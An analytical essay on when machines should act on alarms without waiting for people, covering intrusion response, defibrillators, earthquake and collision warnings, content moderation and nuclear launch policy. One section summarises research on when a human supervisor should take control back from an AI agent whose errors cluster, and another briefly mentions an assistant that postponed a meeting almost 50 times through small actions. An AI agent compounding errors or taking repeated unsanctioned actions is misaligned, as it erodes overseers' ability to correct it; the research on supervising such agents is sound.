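| 1 in 100,000 | $10.0m | $2.8m | $5.0m | $9.5m |
| 1 in 400,000 | $10.0m | $2.2m | $2.0m | $2.4m |
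| 1 in 1,000,000 | $10.0m | $2.1m | $1.4m | $0.95m |

If no temporary hold is available, the company should switch from automatic isolation to waiting for review when attacks become rarer than 1 in 45,000. If a hold is available, the company should stop isolating automatically at a much higher base rate, 1 in 10,400, and should hardly ever let a suspected attack run at full speed during a review. If the hold cost less than about $58,000 per false alarm, review without a hold would not be the cheapest option at any base rate.

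The company's base rate of 1 in 10,000 is almost exactly on the first boundary. Isolating costs $0.91m per alarm and holding costs $0.94m, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in any of the inputs. If review times follow an exponential distribution instead of always being 15 minutes, holding becomes slightly cheaper, at $0.89m. But holding by mistake can waste far more than isolating by mistake. If attacks are ten times rarer than assumed, isolating wastes $7m a year, while if they are ten times more common, holding wastes $75m a year.

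With a hold, improving the analyst's accuracy also saves more than speeding up the review, whereas speed mattered far more under plain review. Of the hold's $0.94m cost per alarm, $0.43m comes from real attacks that the analyst dismisses and $0.32m from delay. Halving the analyst's miss rate would save $0.21m per alarm, while halving the review time would save $0.14m.

The least reliable number here is the estimate that the hold stops 90% of the delay harm. If it stopped only half, the company should isolate at once when the probability of an attack is above 1 in 28,000, and use the hold when it is between 1 in 178,000 and 1 in 28,000. The company should therefore test the hold against staged attacks before relying on it, including attacks designed by people who know how the hold works.

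A hold can also come with a time limit. On the doubling curve, starting the hold at the alarm moves the best limit from 22 minutes to about 39, but lowers the expected loss only from $0.68m to $0.67m, because every false alarm now costs an extra $0.1m. Starting the hold at minute 15 instead lowers the expected loss to $0.64m, because by then the analyst has dealt with most false alarms and a real attack is just becoming expensive. In Scerri and colleagues' notation, this strategy is H(15)DH(24)A.

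### What makes a hold reversible

The calculation assumes that a false alarm costs $0.1m, with no further cost after the responder lifts the hold. An engineer may be able to restore the network settings with one command, but that does not reverse all the effects of the hold.

Suppose a database in the region keeps a copy in another region. If slow traffic makes the copy lose contact for several minutes, the copy may take over as the main version and start accepting orders. When the hold ends, the company has two databases with different orders, and somebody has to reconcile them by hand. A customer may also miss a payment deadline during the hold, and no network command can reverse that loss. The company should therefore test holds on a region running realistic customer systems, and check both those systems and the network after the release.

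The safest holds block actions that are hard to undo. Delaying the deletion of backups by an hour rarely inconveniences an honest customer, but it removes one of the intruders' most damaging options. Delaying large transfers out of the region also helps, because stolen data cannot be recalled. Blocking all logins is riskier, since it may lock out the customer's own staff while they are trying to fix a problem.

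A hold also needs a time limit and a rule for what the responder does when time runs out. Without a limit, the hold could become a long partial outage if the analyst is asleep. An intruder can wait out a hold that expires with no further action. At the company's base rate, an unanswered alarm is still 8.7% likely to be real, so the responder should isolate when the hold ends.

Repeated holds also add up. The assistant that postponed one meeting almost 50 times took a minor, reversible action each time. If attackers can trigger holds, they can slow a region for days at $0.1m a time, so the company should cap the number of holds per period and call a person when it reaches the cap. A hold may also warn real intruders that somebody has noticed them, which could lead them to do as much damage as they can immediately. In that case the damage curve under a hold is not a tenth of the original curve,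 and the company has to measure it separately.

### Letting the machine gather more evidence

The responder can keep collecting evidence while it waits. The one-minute second check described earlier was a single observation, but a detector that receives evidence continuously also needs a rule for when the evidence is sufficient.

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, gives a rule for when to stop gathering evidence and decide. It multiplies the likelihood ratios of the observations as they arrive and stops when the product crosses an upper or lower limit. For a target false-positive rate α and miss rate β, the limits are approximately (1 − β)/α and β/(1 − α). Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average, whether or not the threat is real.

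Suppose each minute of traffic looks suspicious with probability 0.8 during an attack and 0.2 otherwise. A suspicious minute multiplies the odds of an attack by 4, and a quiet minute divides them by 4. With targets of 5% for false positives and 1% for misses, the limits on the product of these factors are 19.8 and 0.0105. The responder therefore confirms an attack after seeing three more suspicious minutes than quiet ones, and dismisses the alarm after seeing four more quiet minutes than suspicious ones. This takes an average of 5 minutes for a real attack and 6.5 for a false alarm. Because the product changes by a factor of 4 each minute, it overshoots the limits, and the actual error rates are below the targets, at 1.6% for false positives and 0.4% for misses.

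On the curve that levels off, a real attack does about $15m of damage during the test, so the expected loss is $1.34m per alarm, more than the $0.91m for isolating at once. On the doubling curve, the expected loss is only $0.06m. If the responder applies the temporary hold during the test, the expected loss on the curve that levels off drops to $0.27m, well below every option in the table of four responses.

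That last figure is too good to trust without checking. The test assumes that each minute's evidence is independent, so if a legitimate overnight migration looked suspicious minute after minute, the test would identify it as an intrusion with high confidence. The hold may also suppress the behaviour the test is meant to detect, because an intruder who cannot reach other machines stops producing the traffic that would reveal them.

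Wald's test assumes that the attack is either already under way or not happening at all, but a detector that watches a network for months has to catch an attack that may begin at any time. Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection, and E. S. Page published a standard method for it, the cumulative sum, in 1954. Using the same evidence as before, the detector adds one point for a suspicious minute and subtracts one for a quiet minute, but never lets the score fall below zero. Without that floor, months of quiet traffic would push the score so low that a new attack would take months to bring it back up.

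| Score that raises the alarm | Average time to detect an attack | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.5 minutes | 2¼ hours |
| 6 | 9.4 minutes | 6 days |
| 9 | 14.4 minutes | 13 months |

Each additional three points delay detection by about five minutes and make false alarms roughly 65 times rarer. That delay can be well worth accepting if damage starts slowly, but not if an attack does $3m of damage a minute. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026), which deals with early warnings that a conversation or an AI agent's task is failing, proves that under an ideal policy, giving accuracy more weight relative to delay never makes the alert earlier.

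### Warning of an attack on Pearl Harbor

An intelligence analyst who sees signs of an approaching attack has a similar choice between warning a commander now and waiting for another signal. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) models this choice. The analyst updates the probability of each possible situation whenever a signal arrives, projects the crisis forward, and calculates the expected loss from issuing each kind of alert now or at any later time. The analyst warns now if that gives the lowest expected loss, and otherwise waits one period and calculates again. Lead time matters because the planned response can't prevent harm if the warning comes too late to carry it out.

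They applied the model to the ten days before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, on the Hawaiian island of Oahu, on 7 December 1941. On 26 November the US Navy located Japan's aircraft carriers in home waters, but after that it intercepted no more of their radio signals. Naval intelligence took the silence to mean that the carriers were still at home. In the model, silence was less likely if the carriers were near some of their possible targets than if they were crossing the open Pacific, so each quiet half-day slightly raised the probability of an attack on Oahu.

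Blum and Paté-Cornell used documents of the time to set starting probabilities of 86% that the target was Manila Bay and 9.5% that it was Oahu. Even on 6 December, their model gave only a 2.5% chance of an attack on Oahu within seven days. Yet it recommended an alert for Oahu as early as 2 December, when the probability was too small to show on their graph. They had assumed that a surprise attack on the fleet would be 100,000 times as bad as an alert, and that the fleet needed two days' notice.

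With that ratio, a probability of about 1 in 100,000 is enough to justify an alert, but this threshold depends heavily on the ratio chosen. Blum and Paté-Cornell found no record of how commanders weighed these costs, so they relied on their own sense of history. They also acknowledge that the model cannot be used to detect wrong starting probabilities, and that the example required about 14,000 probability assessments, although simple rules generated most of them.

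The model also differs from the data centre's because it assumes that war will eventually come, so an alert can be premature but never false. The analyst's only reason to wait is that a later alert costs slightly less in present value. At the data centre, more than nine in ten alarms are false, and the main reason to wait is to find out whether an alarm is real. The company could still treat lead time the same way. If isolation takes two minutes, the responder has to start two minutes before the damage becomes unacceptable.

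### When a person should take control back

All these rules start with an alarm about an outside threat. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) study the reverse handover, in which an AI agent is already working by itself and a person must decide whether its recent mistakes justify stepping in.

They start from the idea that an agent's mistakes may come in clusters. A coding agent that misreads a failed test may edit the wrong file, and the results of that edit may mislead it further. They model this with a Hawkes process, in which each incident temporarily raises the rate of further incidents. To see whether real agents behave this way, they compared predictions with and without incident history on two sets of records. One contained 163 sessions of coding agents, with 52 incidents in the 78 sessions set aside for testing. The other contained 950 runs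 of agents on multi-step tasks, with 270 failures in 9,017 decisions. Incident history improved the predictions on both. The researchers call these analyses exploratory, partly because their labels for the coding incidents are provisional. Better prediction also doesn't prove that one mistake caused the next, since some tasks may be harder than others.

The decision model runs in a simulation, where the supervisor can let the AI work alone or take over and direct it. Taking over allows careful checking but carries a larger penalty, and each change of control adds another. The researchers trained a policy by reinforcement learning, which improves decisions through trial and reward, and gave it a fading memory of recent incidents. When the AI started in control, the policy scored −93.6, compared with −98.1 for leaving the AI in control throughout. When the human started in control, it scored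 −94.7, compared with −96.0 for permanent human control.

The policy depended strongly on how much each incident raised the chance of later ones. When the AI started in control, the human was in charge for 0.9% of the time with this effect at half its normal level, 46% at the normal level and 74% at one and a half times that level. Raising the fixed cost of human control from 0.75 to 1.25 times its normal level cut the human's share from 76% to 14%. A higher switching cost made the policy keep whoever had started in control.

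These percentages describe the simulation and should not guide staffing. Yan and colleagues assumed that checking makes mistakes less likely to spread, without measuring whether it does, and that the supervisor sees every incident immediately. The policy controls only the rate of handovers, so a takeover comes after a random delay. The researchers say that critical incidents may need an immediate override, which their model does not include.

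At the data centre, a cluster of confirmed intrusions favours faster automatic isolation, while a cluster of false shutdowns favours giving the analyst control until someone fixes the detector. The two situations can look the same until someone confirms what caused the alarms.

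## Results from systems that act without waiting

The data-centre company has never had to apply its rules for isolating, holding and waiting to a real intrusion. In medicine, seismology and aviation, machines already act within seconds, and the people who configure them have been able to compare their rules with the outcomes.

### Defibrillators that waited longer

An implanted defibrillator monitors a patient's heartbeat and treats dangerously fast rhythms. It first tries a short burst of rapid pacing, which is painless, and gives a shock if that fails. Someone whose heart is fibrillating will die without quick treatment. But the device can mistake a harmless rhythm for a dangerous one. Shocks can weaken the heart and distress the patient, and needless pacing may do harm too.

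The MADIT-RIT trial (2012) tested whether faster treatment was better. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Review of Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality with ICD Programming (MADIT-RIT)* (2014), doctors randomly assigned 1,500 patients at risk of a first cardiac arrest to one of three settings, which differed in how long the device waited before treating a fast rhythm:

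| Heartbeats per minute | Conventional | High-rate | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170–199 | 2.5 seconds | No treatment | 60 seconds |
| 200–249 | 1 second | 2.5 seconds | 12 seconds |
| 250 or more | 1 second | 2.5 seconds | 2.5 seconds |

An independent panel judged whether each treatment had been appropriate. About 20% of patients with conventional settings received inappropriate pacing, compared with 4% in the high-rate group and 5% in the delayed group. About 6% of patients with conventional settings received inappropriate shocks, compared with 3% in each of the other groups. The risk of death was 55% lower with the high-rate setting than with the conventional one, and 44% lower with the delayed setting, though the latter difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Fainting was slightly more common in the high-rate and delayed groups. The increases could easily be due to chance,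 but the trial was too small to rule out a doubling of the risk.

MADIT-RIT is therefore good evidence that the fastest response isn't always best, but weaker evidence that waiting itself helps, because deaths fell most clearly in the group whose devices mostly left slower rhythms untreated. In the company's terms, the high-rate group had a higher alarm threshold and the delayed group had a longer review.

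Appropriate pacing also fell, from 111 patients in the conventional group to 38 and 20 in the other two. *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?* (De Sensi, Baratta and Limbruno, 2026) cites a later analysis which found that many of these rhythms stopped by themselves during the longer wait. The conventional devices had identified them correctly but treated them unnecessarily.

The company's model has no such outcome, because it counts every isolation during a real attack as the right decision. Some intrusions may also stall on their own, so the $100m loss from an uncontained attack has to be an average that includes them. If that figure came only from attacks that spread, about three-quarters of all attacks would have to stall before a 15-minute review became cheaper than isolating at once.

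Longer waits and higher thresholds have since become standard. In an editorial quoted by Stuart in *AHA*, the cardiologist Bruce Wilkoff advised "waiting for certainty of detection before implementing therapy" and accepted that this would make devices miss some important rhythms. (Boston Scientific, which makes defibrillators, funded the trial.) Devices did miss some, and the *2019 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS focused update to 2015 expert consensus statement* (Stiles, Fauchier and colleagues, 2020) revised the recommended settings after doctors reported patients who had come to harm under them. One manufacturer added an algorithm to detect fibrillation whose electrical signal is too weak for the normal detector. Delayed settings may increase the risk of missing such fibrillation, as Okubo, Matsuzaki and colleagues (2024) explain in *Utility of using far‐field R‐wave signals*. In *A Case of VF Misclassification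 Corrected by VF Therapy Assurance*, a patient whose device had this algorithm got a first shock 24 seconds after fibrillation began.

Stiles and colleagues still give the trials more weight than individual reports, because the reports are one-sided. Doctors record in detail every failure to treat, but a patient who avoids a needless shock never knows it. Automatic isolation at the data centre would produce the opposite bias, because every customer would notice a needless shutdown while nobody would see the damage that a justified one had prevented.

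A wearable defibrillator waits for a set interval before giving a shock, and a conscious patient can press buttons to stop it. De Sensi and colleagues describe a European registry of 781 patients in which 22 stopped 47 treatments this way. In 24 of those episodes, the patient had a sustained fast rhythm from the lower chambers of the heart, the kind that the device is meant to treat, but was well enough to press the buttons. Waiting for the patient works because pressing the buttons is evidence that the heart is still pumping. A patient whose heart has stopped pumping cannot press them. A customer who replies "that's us" gives the company much weaker evidence, since an intruder using the customer's account could send the same message.

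### Earthquake warnings and the value of another second

An earthquake sends out fast, weak waves ahead of the slower waves that do most of the damage. Sensors near the source detect the fast waves and send a warning electronically, which gives more distant places between a few seconds and about a minute to act. Wu, Beck and Heaton (2012) argue in *Decision criteria for Earthquake Early Warning applications* that waiting for a person to decide would use up too much of this time. They propose an automatic framework called ePAD, which chooses the action with the highest expected utility given the data so far.

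When the only choice is whether to act, and the losses are simple enough, the framework reduces to an earlier rule that Beck developed with others. The system acts if the probability of strong shaking exceeds

C_fa/(C_save + C_fa)

where C_fa is the cost of a false alarm and C_save is the loss that acting would prevent. This has the same form as the company's threshold for isolating a region rather than ignoring an alarm.

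Wu and colleagues tried the framework on an evacuation alarm for a hypothetical four-storey building in Los Angeles. They assumed that the alarm would save 8 of 20 lives if the building collapsed and 1.6 of 2 if it partly collapsed, and that the disruption was as bad as losing 0.2 of a life. The alarm should then sound when the probability of collapse exceeds about 0.6%. If only full collapses mattered, the threshold would be 0.2/8, or 2.5%. (The example is only a test of the method, since people should normally take cover in an earthquake instead of running outside.)

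Sensor data improve from second to second, so waiting for the next update can lead to a better decision. Wu (2014), in *Future of Earthquake Early Warning*, calculates the value of waiting and allows for actions that the system may not have time to finish. Suppose a controller can stop a lift at the nearest floor and open its doors. A needless stop counts as a loss of 1 unit, trapping people counts as a loss of 10, and the probability of strong shaking is 20%. Stopping now has an expected loss of 0.8. If the next update would show for certain whether strong shaking was coming, but had a 10% chance of arriving too late, waiting would have an expected loss of 0.2 × 0.1 × 10, or 0.2. Stopping now is better only if that chance is above 40%. *An Engineering Application of Earthquake Early Warning* (2015) works through lift control in more detail, with different lead times and levels of uncertainty.

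Most existing uses of earthquake early warning are cheap and simple to activate. Wu and colleagues say one of the most successful is the system that protects Japan's high-speed Shinkansen trains. A needless stop delays passengers, but a train that brakes too late could still be running at full speed when the ground starts to shake.

Japan's national system gave effective warnings in the magnitude 9 Tohoku earthquake of March 2011 but produced many false alarms afterwards. Its software allowed for only one earthquake at a time, so it could mistake the signals from two small, simultaneous aftershocks for the distant edges of one large earthquake. Wu developed a method that allows for several simultaneous earthquakes and tested it on 850 from the weeks around the disaster. The data-centre company's responder could make the same mistake if two customers moved their systems on the same night and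 it treated the traffic as one spreading intrusion.

### Collision alerts for pilots who respond slowly

Kuchar and Drumm (2007), in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, put the rate of mid-air collisions for jet transports at one per 100 million flight hours. The existing warning system predicts the paths of nearby aircraft by extending them in a straight line and assumes that pilots respond after five seconds. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, report that in some situations more than 80% of this existing system's alerts come during normal procedures with no risk of collision.

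A collision warning system's assumption that pilots will follow its instructions can be dangerously wrong. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew descended on a controller's instructions while the warning system was telling them to climb. The other crew was following the system's instruction to descend, and the software did not change that instruction to a climb.

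The replacement, ACAS X, uses explicit numerical penalties. A near collision has a very large penalty and an alert a small one, with further penalties for reversing an instruction or demanding a steeper climb or descent. The designers represent the positions and speeds of the two aircraft as up to 10 million states. A computer starts at the moment of potential collision and works backwards one step at a time. For each state, it adds the penalty for each possible action to the average penalty of the states that may follow, weighted by their probabilities, and keeps the action with the lowest total. The system on the aircraft looks up the resulting table every second.

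In a simplified version where every pilot takes exactly five seconds to respond, the system gives no alert in the last five seconds because the pilot couldn't respond in time. The real design assigns probabilities to a wide range of response times, so a late alert can still be worthwhile. When two aircraft are at nearly the same height, it can be better to wait briefly and see which one ends up higher, because an immediate instruction might send a pilot the wrong way. The benefit of waiting surprised many people who had worked on the older system for years.

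In simulations, ACAS X gave 40% fewer alerts than the older system. It also cut the probability of a near collision to 4.8% of what it would be with no system, compared with 9.0% for the older system. Better models therefore reduced both kinds of error at once, which moving a threshold on the same detector can't do. But ACAS X gave over a third more alerts when aircraft approached parallel runways, because the designers had not included those approaches in the model.

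*Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes later tuning to make the alerts more acceptable in everyday operations. The logic was still being tested at MIT Lincoln Laboratory in July 2025, according to the laboratory's *Can AI replace air traffic controllers* (2025).

### Fighter jets that pull up by themselves

Three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths have come from flying a working aircraft into the ground, often because the pilot was disoriented or unconscious. The US Air Force tried six warning systems in turn, but the accident rate per flight hour did not change, as programme manager Amy Burns told Air Force Magazine. An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning, and the systems warned conscious pilots so early and so often that some switched them off.

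The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the Air Force began installing in September 2014, takes control without waiting for the pilot. It compares the aircraft's predicted recovery path with a digital map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to run out of room to avoid the ground, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up hard and then returns control to the pilot. Pilots can switch the system off or help it pull up faster.

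Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* lists three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because pilots would turn off a system that spoiled their missions.

The designers met the second requirement by studying how close pilots were willing to get to the ground. In test flights, pilots didn't want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact. The system therefore acts when there are between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds left to react, which is too late for a pilot to recover unaided but early enough for the computer. Waiting until then adds almost no risk, and by that point the pilot is very unlikely to be so close to impact on purpose.

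The system saved two pilots within four months. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, has since credited it with 12 saves involving 13 pilots in *Auto GCAS*. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, it can prevent 98% of such crashes. The technology moved to the F-35 in 2019. Engineers have also adjusted its predictions and safety margins to protect pilots in more situations with fewer needless activations, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe*.

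A count of saves leaves out crashes that the system failed to prevent and pull-ups that weren't needed. Still, each save is better evidence that the intervention was needed than a defibrillator's shock is. An aircraft diving at the ground with less than a second left would almost certainly have crashed, whereas a fast heart rhythm might have stopped by itself.

The most useful idea here for the company may be to look for actions with no innocent explanation, such as logging in with a decoy account that nobody has any reason to use. The responder could isolate a region on that evidence and leave ambiguous traffic to the analyst.

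### Posts that do harm while they wait

Online platforms have more time to decide but far more cases. In 2023 Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and had about 15,000 reviewers, or about 4 million posts per reviewer. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, model a platform where software immediately keeps or removes each post and may also send it to a human reviewer. The software's decision stands until the reviewer confirms or reverses it.

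Let g be the expected harm per period from the software's better guess, and n the number of periods for which people would view the post. Without a review, the expected loss is gn. A review after d periods reduces it to gd, because reviewers in the model never make mistakes. But each review also delays the posts behind it, as in Wang and Rachev's queue.

In their example, one post arrives each period and reviewers can finish only one every two periods on average. Sending no posts to review wastes the reviewers. Sending every post makes the queue grow without limit, so that most reviews come too late to matter. Lykouris and Weng's rule sends a post to review only if the harm it would do unreviewed is large enough compared with the number of similar posts already waiting. With one type of post, the queue's limit is about g√n. Setting g to 1 and n to 10,000 gives a limit of about 100 posts and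 these losses:

| Policy | Average loss per post |
|---|---|
| Software alone | 10,000 |
| Review every post | At least 6,700 |
| Review only while about 100 or fewer are waiting | About 5,100 |
| Review half the posts instantly (impossible in practice) | 5,000 |

More generally, they prove that the rule's extra loss over such an ideal grows with the square root of the longest viewing time, while the extra loss from either extreme policy can grow in direct proportion to that time. They also prove that no fixed deterministic policy can improve on the square-root rate. These results are mathematical and supported by simulations, but don't come from a deployed platform.

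In Lykouris and Weng's most relevant example for a novel threat, reviewers are busy with long-lived text posts when short-lived videos begin to arrive, 95% of them harmful. The text queue is always longer, so reviewers never reach the videos. The software never gets a label for a video, so it treats videos as harmless by default and leaves them all up. To prevent this, Lykouris and Weng reserve one priority place in the queue for a post whose label would improve future decisions. The company could similarly have its analyst review an occasional unfamiliar event, even one with a low score.

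In the model, isolating first and reviewing immediately afterwards may also reduce losses. Suppose the company's $1m false shutdown represents two hours offline, and the cost builds up steadily. If the responder isolates the region and the analyst restores it after 15 minutes when the alarm seems false, the expected loss is $0.63m per alarm, compared with $0.91m for isolation without that review. Most of the remaining loss comes from real attacks that the analyst mistakes for false alarms. If most of the cost of a shutdown comes in its first minute, a quick review will save much less.

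### What carries over to a rare and hostile threat

| System | Time to decide | Cost of needless action | Cost of late or no action | Can anyone tell afterwards whether action was needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implanted defibrillator | 1 to 60 seconds | Distress, heart damage, possibly death | Fainting or death | Often not |
| Earthquake warning | Seconds to a minute | Delays and lost business | Injuries and deaths | Yes, once the shaking arrives |
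| ACAS X | Tens of seconds | Disrupted flights, less trust in alerts | Mid-air collision | Usually, from radar tracks |
| Auto GCAS | Under 1.5 seconds | Interrupted missions | Crash | Yes, from the flight path |
| Content moderation | As long as people view the post | Loss of harmless posts | Spread of harmful posts | Only if someone reviews the post |
| Data centre | Seconds to an hour | $1m | Up to $100m | Often not, because isolation stops the attack from developing |

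Collisions are too rare to count in ordinary radar data, but the ACAS X team could still design a good system by replaying more than 100,000 real encounters that had triggered alerts and simulating more dangerous ones. This worked because engineers understand how aircraft move and pilots aren't trying to collide. The company can similarly stage attacks, but its results will depend on how well its staged attacker resembles the real one.

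A company that has one attack a year also can't repeat MADIT-RIT on its own network. That trial needed 1,500 patients and still left the effect of the delayed setting on deaths uncertain. If the company randomly chose between isolating and waiting, it would learn almost nothing in a decade about losses from real attacks. It could run a randomised comparison with staged attacks, or join other companies in one.

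The trial's delayed setting, like the stopping rule for timed handovers, allows less waiting when the danger grows faster. The company could give the analyst 15 minutes when one account behaves oddly, but no time when another machine is compromised every few seconds.

Even without an opponent, automated systems had trouble with situations their designers had left out. The Japanese warning system mishandled aftershocks, and ACAS X mishandled parallel runways. Both kinds of failure happened often enough for engineers to notice and study them. An unfamiliar kind of intrusion might happen only once, and the company might see the gap in its model only after the damage.

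The biggest limit on the comparison is that intruders try to evade the system, while terrain and hearts do not. An intruder who discovers a fixed delay, like the defibrillator's 60 seconds, can finish the most damaging step before it ends, or keep each burst of activity too short to trigger a response. (Content moderators also face people who try to evade them, but Lykouris and Weng's model doesn't include this.) An intruder who recognises the decoy account can avoid it or use it to provoke a false alarm.

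## When a false alarm could itself be catastrophic

So far, a false alarm has cost the data-centre company at most $1m. Now suppose the region also hosts the software that balances a national electricity grid, so isolating it by mistake would cost $100m, as much as an uncontained attack. Every other input stays the same.

Acting at once now costs $91m per alarm, because more than nine alarms in ten are false. It beats waiting only if the odds that an alarm is real exceed 2.1 to 1, which is $90m (the benefit of reviewing a false alarm) divided by $42.4m (the cost of reviewing a real attack). Those odds equal a posterior probability of about 68%. Dividing them by the alarm's likelihood ratio of 950 gives a threshold base rate of about 1 in 450, or 22 attacks a year. When a false shutdown cost $1m, the threshold was one attack every four and a half years.

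Review has also become expensive, because the analyst still approves a tenth of false alarms. Reviewing an alarm costs the company $12.8m, while ignoring it would cost $8.7m.

| Base rate | Attacks a year | Cheapest response |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 450 | More than 22 | Isolate at once |
| 1 in 450 to 1 in 5,500 | 1.8 to 22 | Wait for the analyst |
| Below 1 in 5,500 | Fewer than 1.8 | Ignore the alarm |

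An analyst who knew the stakes would demand stronger evidence. With the same sensitivity, the best criterion approves only 0.7% of false alarms and dismisses 31% of real attacks. Review then costs $5.7m per alarm, or $3.6m if a temporary hold still costs only $0.1m. The tendency to dismiss rare targets was expensive when false shutdowns were cheap, but here it would bring the analyst close to the best criterion without any training.

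Speed alone can no longer justify automatic action. Even if a real attack did all its damage before the analyst could answer, isolating immediately would be the best choice only if the alarm were more likely to be real than false.

The company could instead raise the alarm threshold so that the responder acts only on overwhelming evidence. Under the bell-curve model, the best setting catches 66% of attacks and gives one false alarm in 12 years. The total loss is $42m a year, compared with $68m when the stricter analyst reviews every alarm at the current setting. But by the 3/n rule, the company would need 37 years of traffic without a false alarm to confirm such a low false-positive rate. If the true rate were more than about four times as high, review would be better.

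All these figures count the $100m harm from isolation only when the alarm is false. If isolation did the same harm during a real attack, the company would gain nothing by stopping a $100m attack, and it should never isolate the region, however sure it was that the attack was real.

### Four policies for launching nuclear missiles

A country that detects incoming missiles can launch its own before they land or wait to see whether the warning is true. *Warning Systems and Defense Policy* (Paté-Cornell and Neu, 1985) compared four policies for US forces: launch on impact, launch on attack assessment, launch under attack and launch on warning. Under launch on impact, the forces would wait for nuclear explosions before launching, while under launch on warning they would act on the first sensor reports.

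For each policy, Paté-Cornell and Neu's method calculates the probability of an accidental strike and the probability of being unable to respond to an attack. A country might be unable to respond because its command system fails or because the attack destroys part of its forces. Moving away from launch on impact reduces the risk of being unable to respond but increases the risk of an accidental strike. The model includes the steps that authorise a launch and what they call a "very crude" analysis of how many weapons would survive.

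Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, define the two fastest policies by the evidence they require. Launch on warning needs a signal from either satellites or radar, and launch under attack needs both. Confirmation takes time, so it leaves leaders less time to decide. The likeliest decision times in the paper's *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) are:

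| Apparent attack | Launch under attack | Launch on warning |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missile towards the United States | 15 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Submarine missile towards the United States | Almost none | 3 minutes |
| Land-based missile towards Russia | 11 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Submarine missile towards Russia | Almost none | Almost none |

Waiting for a second kind of sensor to confirm an attack takes about five minutes when the missile comes from the other side of the world, but it uses up nearly all the available time when the missile comes from a nearby submarine. After six false alarms between 1978 and 1980, Marsh (1985) modelled the US warning system in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*. She found that accidental war was not very probable under a launch-under-attack policy but significantly more likely under a launch-on-warning policy.

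The benefit of acting fast is harder to define here than in the data centre, where isolating a region stops an intrusion. Launching missiles doesn't stop the ones already in the air. A fast launch mainly preserves the ability to retaliate, which is meant to deter an attack. According to the National Security Archive (2019), planners also wanted to destroy "time urgent" targets, such as missile bases and command centres, as soon as a warning came.

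How much a slower launch would give up is also in dispute. Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2023), in *Prove It Before You Use It*, cite simulations in which hundreds of US missiles in silos survive a first strike. If the simulations are right, waiting would give up much less than planners in the 1970s feared.

The tiny probability that justified an alert in Blum and Paté-Cornell's Pearl Harbor example would not justify a launch. A launch needs far stronger evidence because a mistaken one would cause the war it was meant to answer.

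### Updating on signals from imperfect sensors

A commander rarely has to judge a signal in isolation. In *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck (1995) apply Bayes' rule to signals from satellites, radar and other sensors. Because there is little evidence for estimating the sensors' error rates, they ask how to handle uncertainty about those rates and whether it should affect a decision that could lead to accidental nuclear war.

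The mean base rate was enough to choose between the company's two fixed policies, but the mean error rate is not enough when signals repeat. Suppose a sensor always detects a real attack. There is a 90% chance that it is sound and gives a false signal 1 time in 10,000, and a 10% chance that it is faulty and does so 1 time in 10. The mean false-positive rate is about 1%, so a first signal has a likelihood ratio of about 100. Treating two signals as independent would give a combined ratio of nearly 10,000. The correct ratio is 1,000 because, if there is no attack, the first signal almost certainly came from a faulty sensor, which has a 1 in 10 chance of giving another.

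Barrett and colleagues list a faulty computer chip and a training tape loaded at the wrong time among the causes of past false alarms. A training tape simulates an attack, so it can produce a series of signals that agree with one another.

According to the analyst Bruce Blair, whom Barrett and colleagues quote, the US warning centre, NORAD, used a simpler rule than Bayes' rule. It gave equal weight to satellites, radar and strategic intelligence, and any two of the three could justify a high-confidence assessment. In a crisis, intelligence would already point to an attack, so a single false signal from satellites or radar could be enough for that assessment. NORAD also treated an unexplained sensor failure during a crisis as a sign of attack, because it worried that saboteurs might have caused it.

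Accepting weaker evidence in a crisis is reasonable because attacks are more likely then, but counting votes doesn't account for how much more likely. If a crisis raised the probability of an attack to 1 in 10,000 and the sensor were as good as the company's responder, one signal would raise the posterior to only 8.7%, too low to count as "high confidence".

### Estimating the risk of inadvertent war

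Barrett and colleagues estimated how often the United States or Russia would launch missiles after mistaking a false alarm for an attack. They used a fault tree, a diagram of the events that must occur together for a system to fail. They then ran the model 10,000 times, drawing each input from a range of values.

| Input | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a US–Russian crisis | 0 to 6% a year, most likely 2% | One to three crises in 50 years |
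| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | The Cuban missile crisis |
| Alarms from one kind of sensor | 43 to 255 a year | US records, 1977–83 |
| Alarms confirmed by a second kind | 0 or 2 a year | US records, 1977–83 |
| Average time to resolve a false alarm | 1 to 6 minutes | Earlier models |
| Chance that leaders launch on a serious false alarm in calm times | 0 to 100%, averaging 33% | One case, in Russia in 1995 |
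| The same chance in a crisis | 0 to 100%, all equally likely | No cases |

The alarm counts come from records, but the last two rows are close to pure guesses. In the Russian case, the warning system flagged a Norwegian scientific rocket as a possible submarine-launched missile, and leaders decided not to launch.

The time to resolve a false alarm follows an exponential distribution, like the analyst's review times at the data centre. If the average is 3.5 minutes, a false alarm has a 0.3% chance of outlasting the decision time under launch on warning when it appears to be a land-based missile heading for the United States, and a 40% chance when it appears to be a submarine-launched missile.

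The United States averaged 143 single-sensor alarms a year over the period on record, so about eight would occur in a three-week crisis. If half looked like submarine missiles, one or two would probably remain unresolved when the decision time ran out. Most such alarms would still not lead to war because, in the model, only a small share of them reach the country's leaders.

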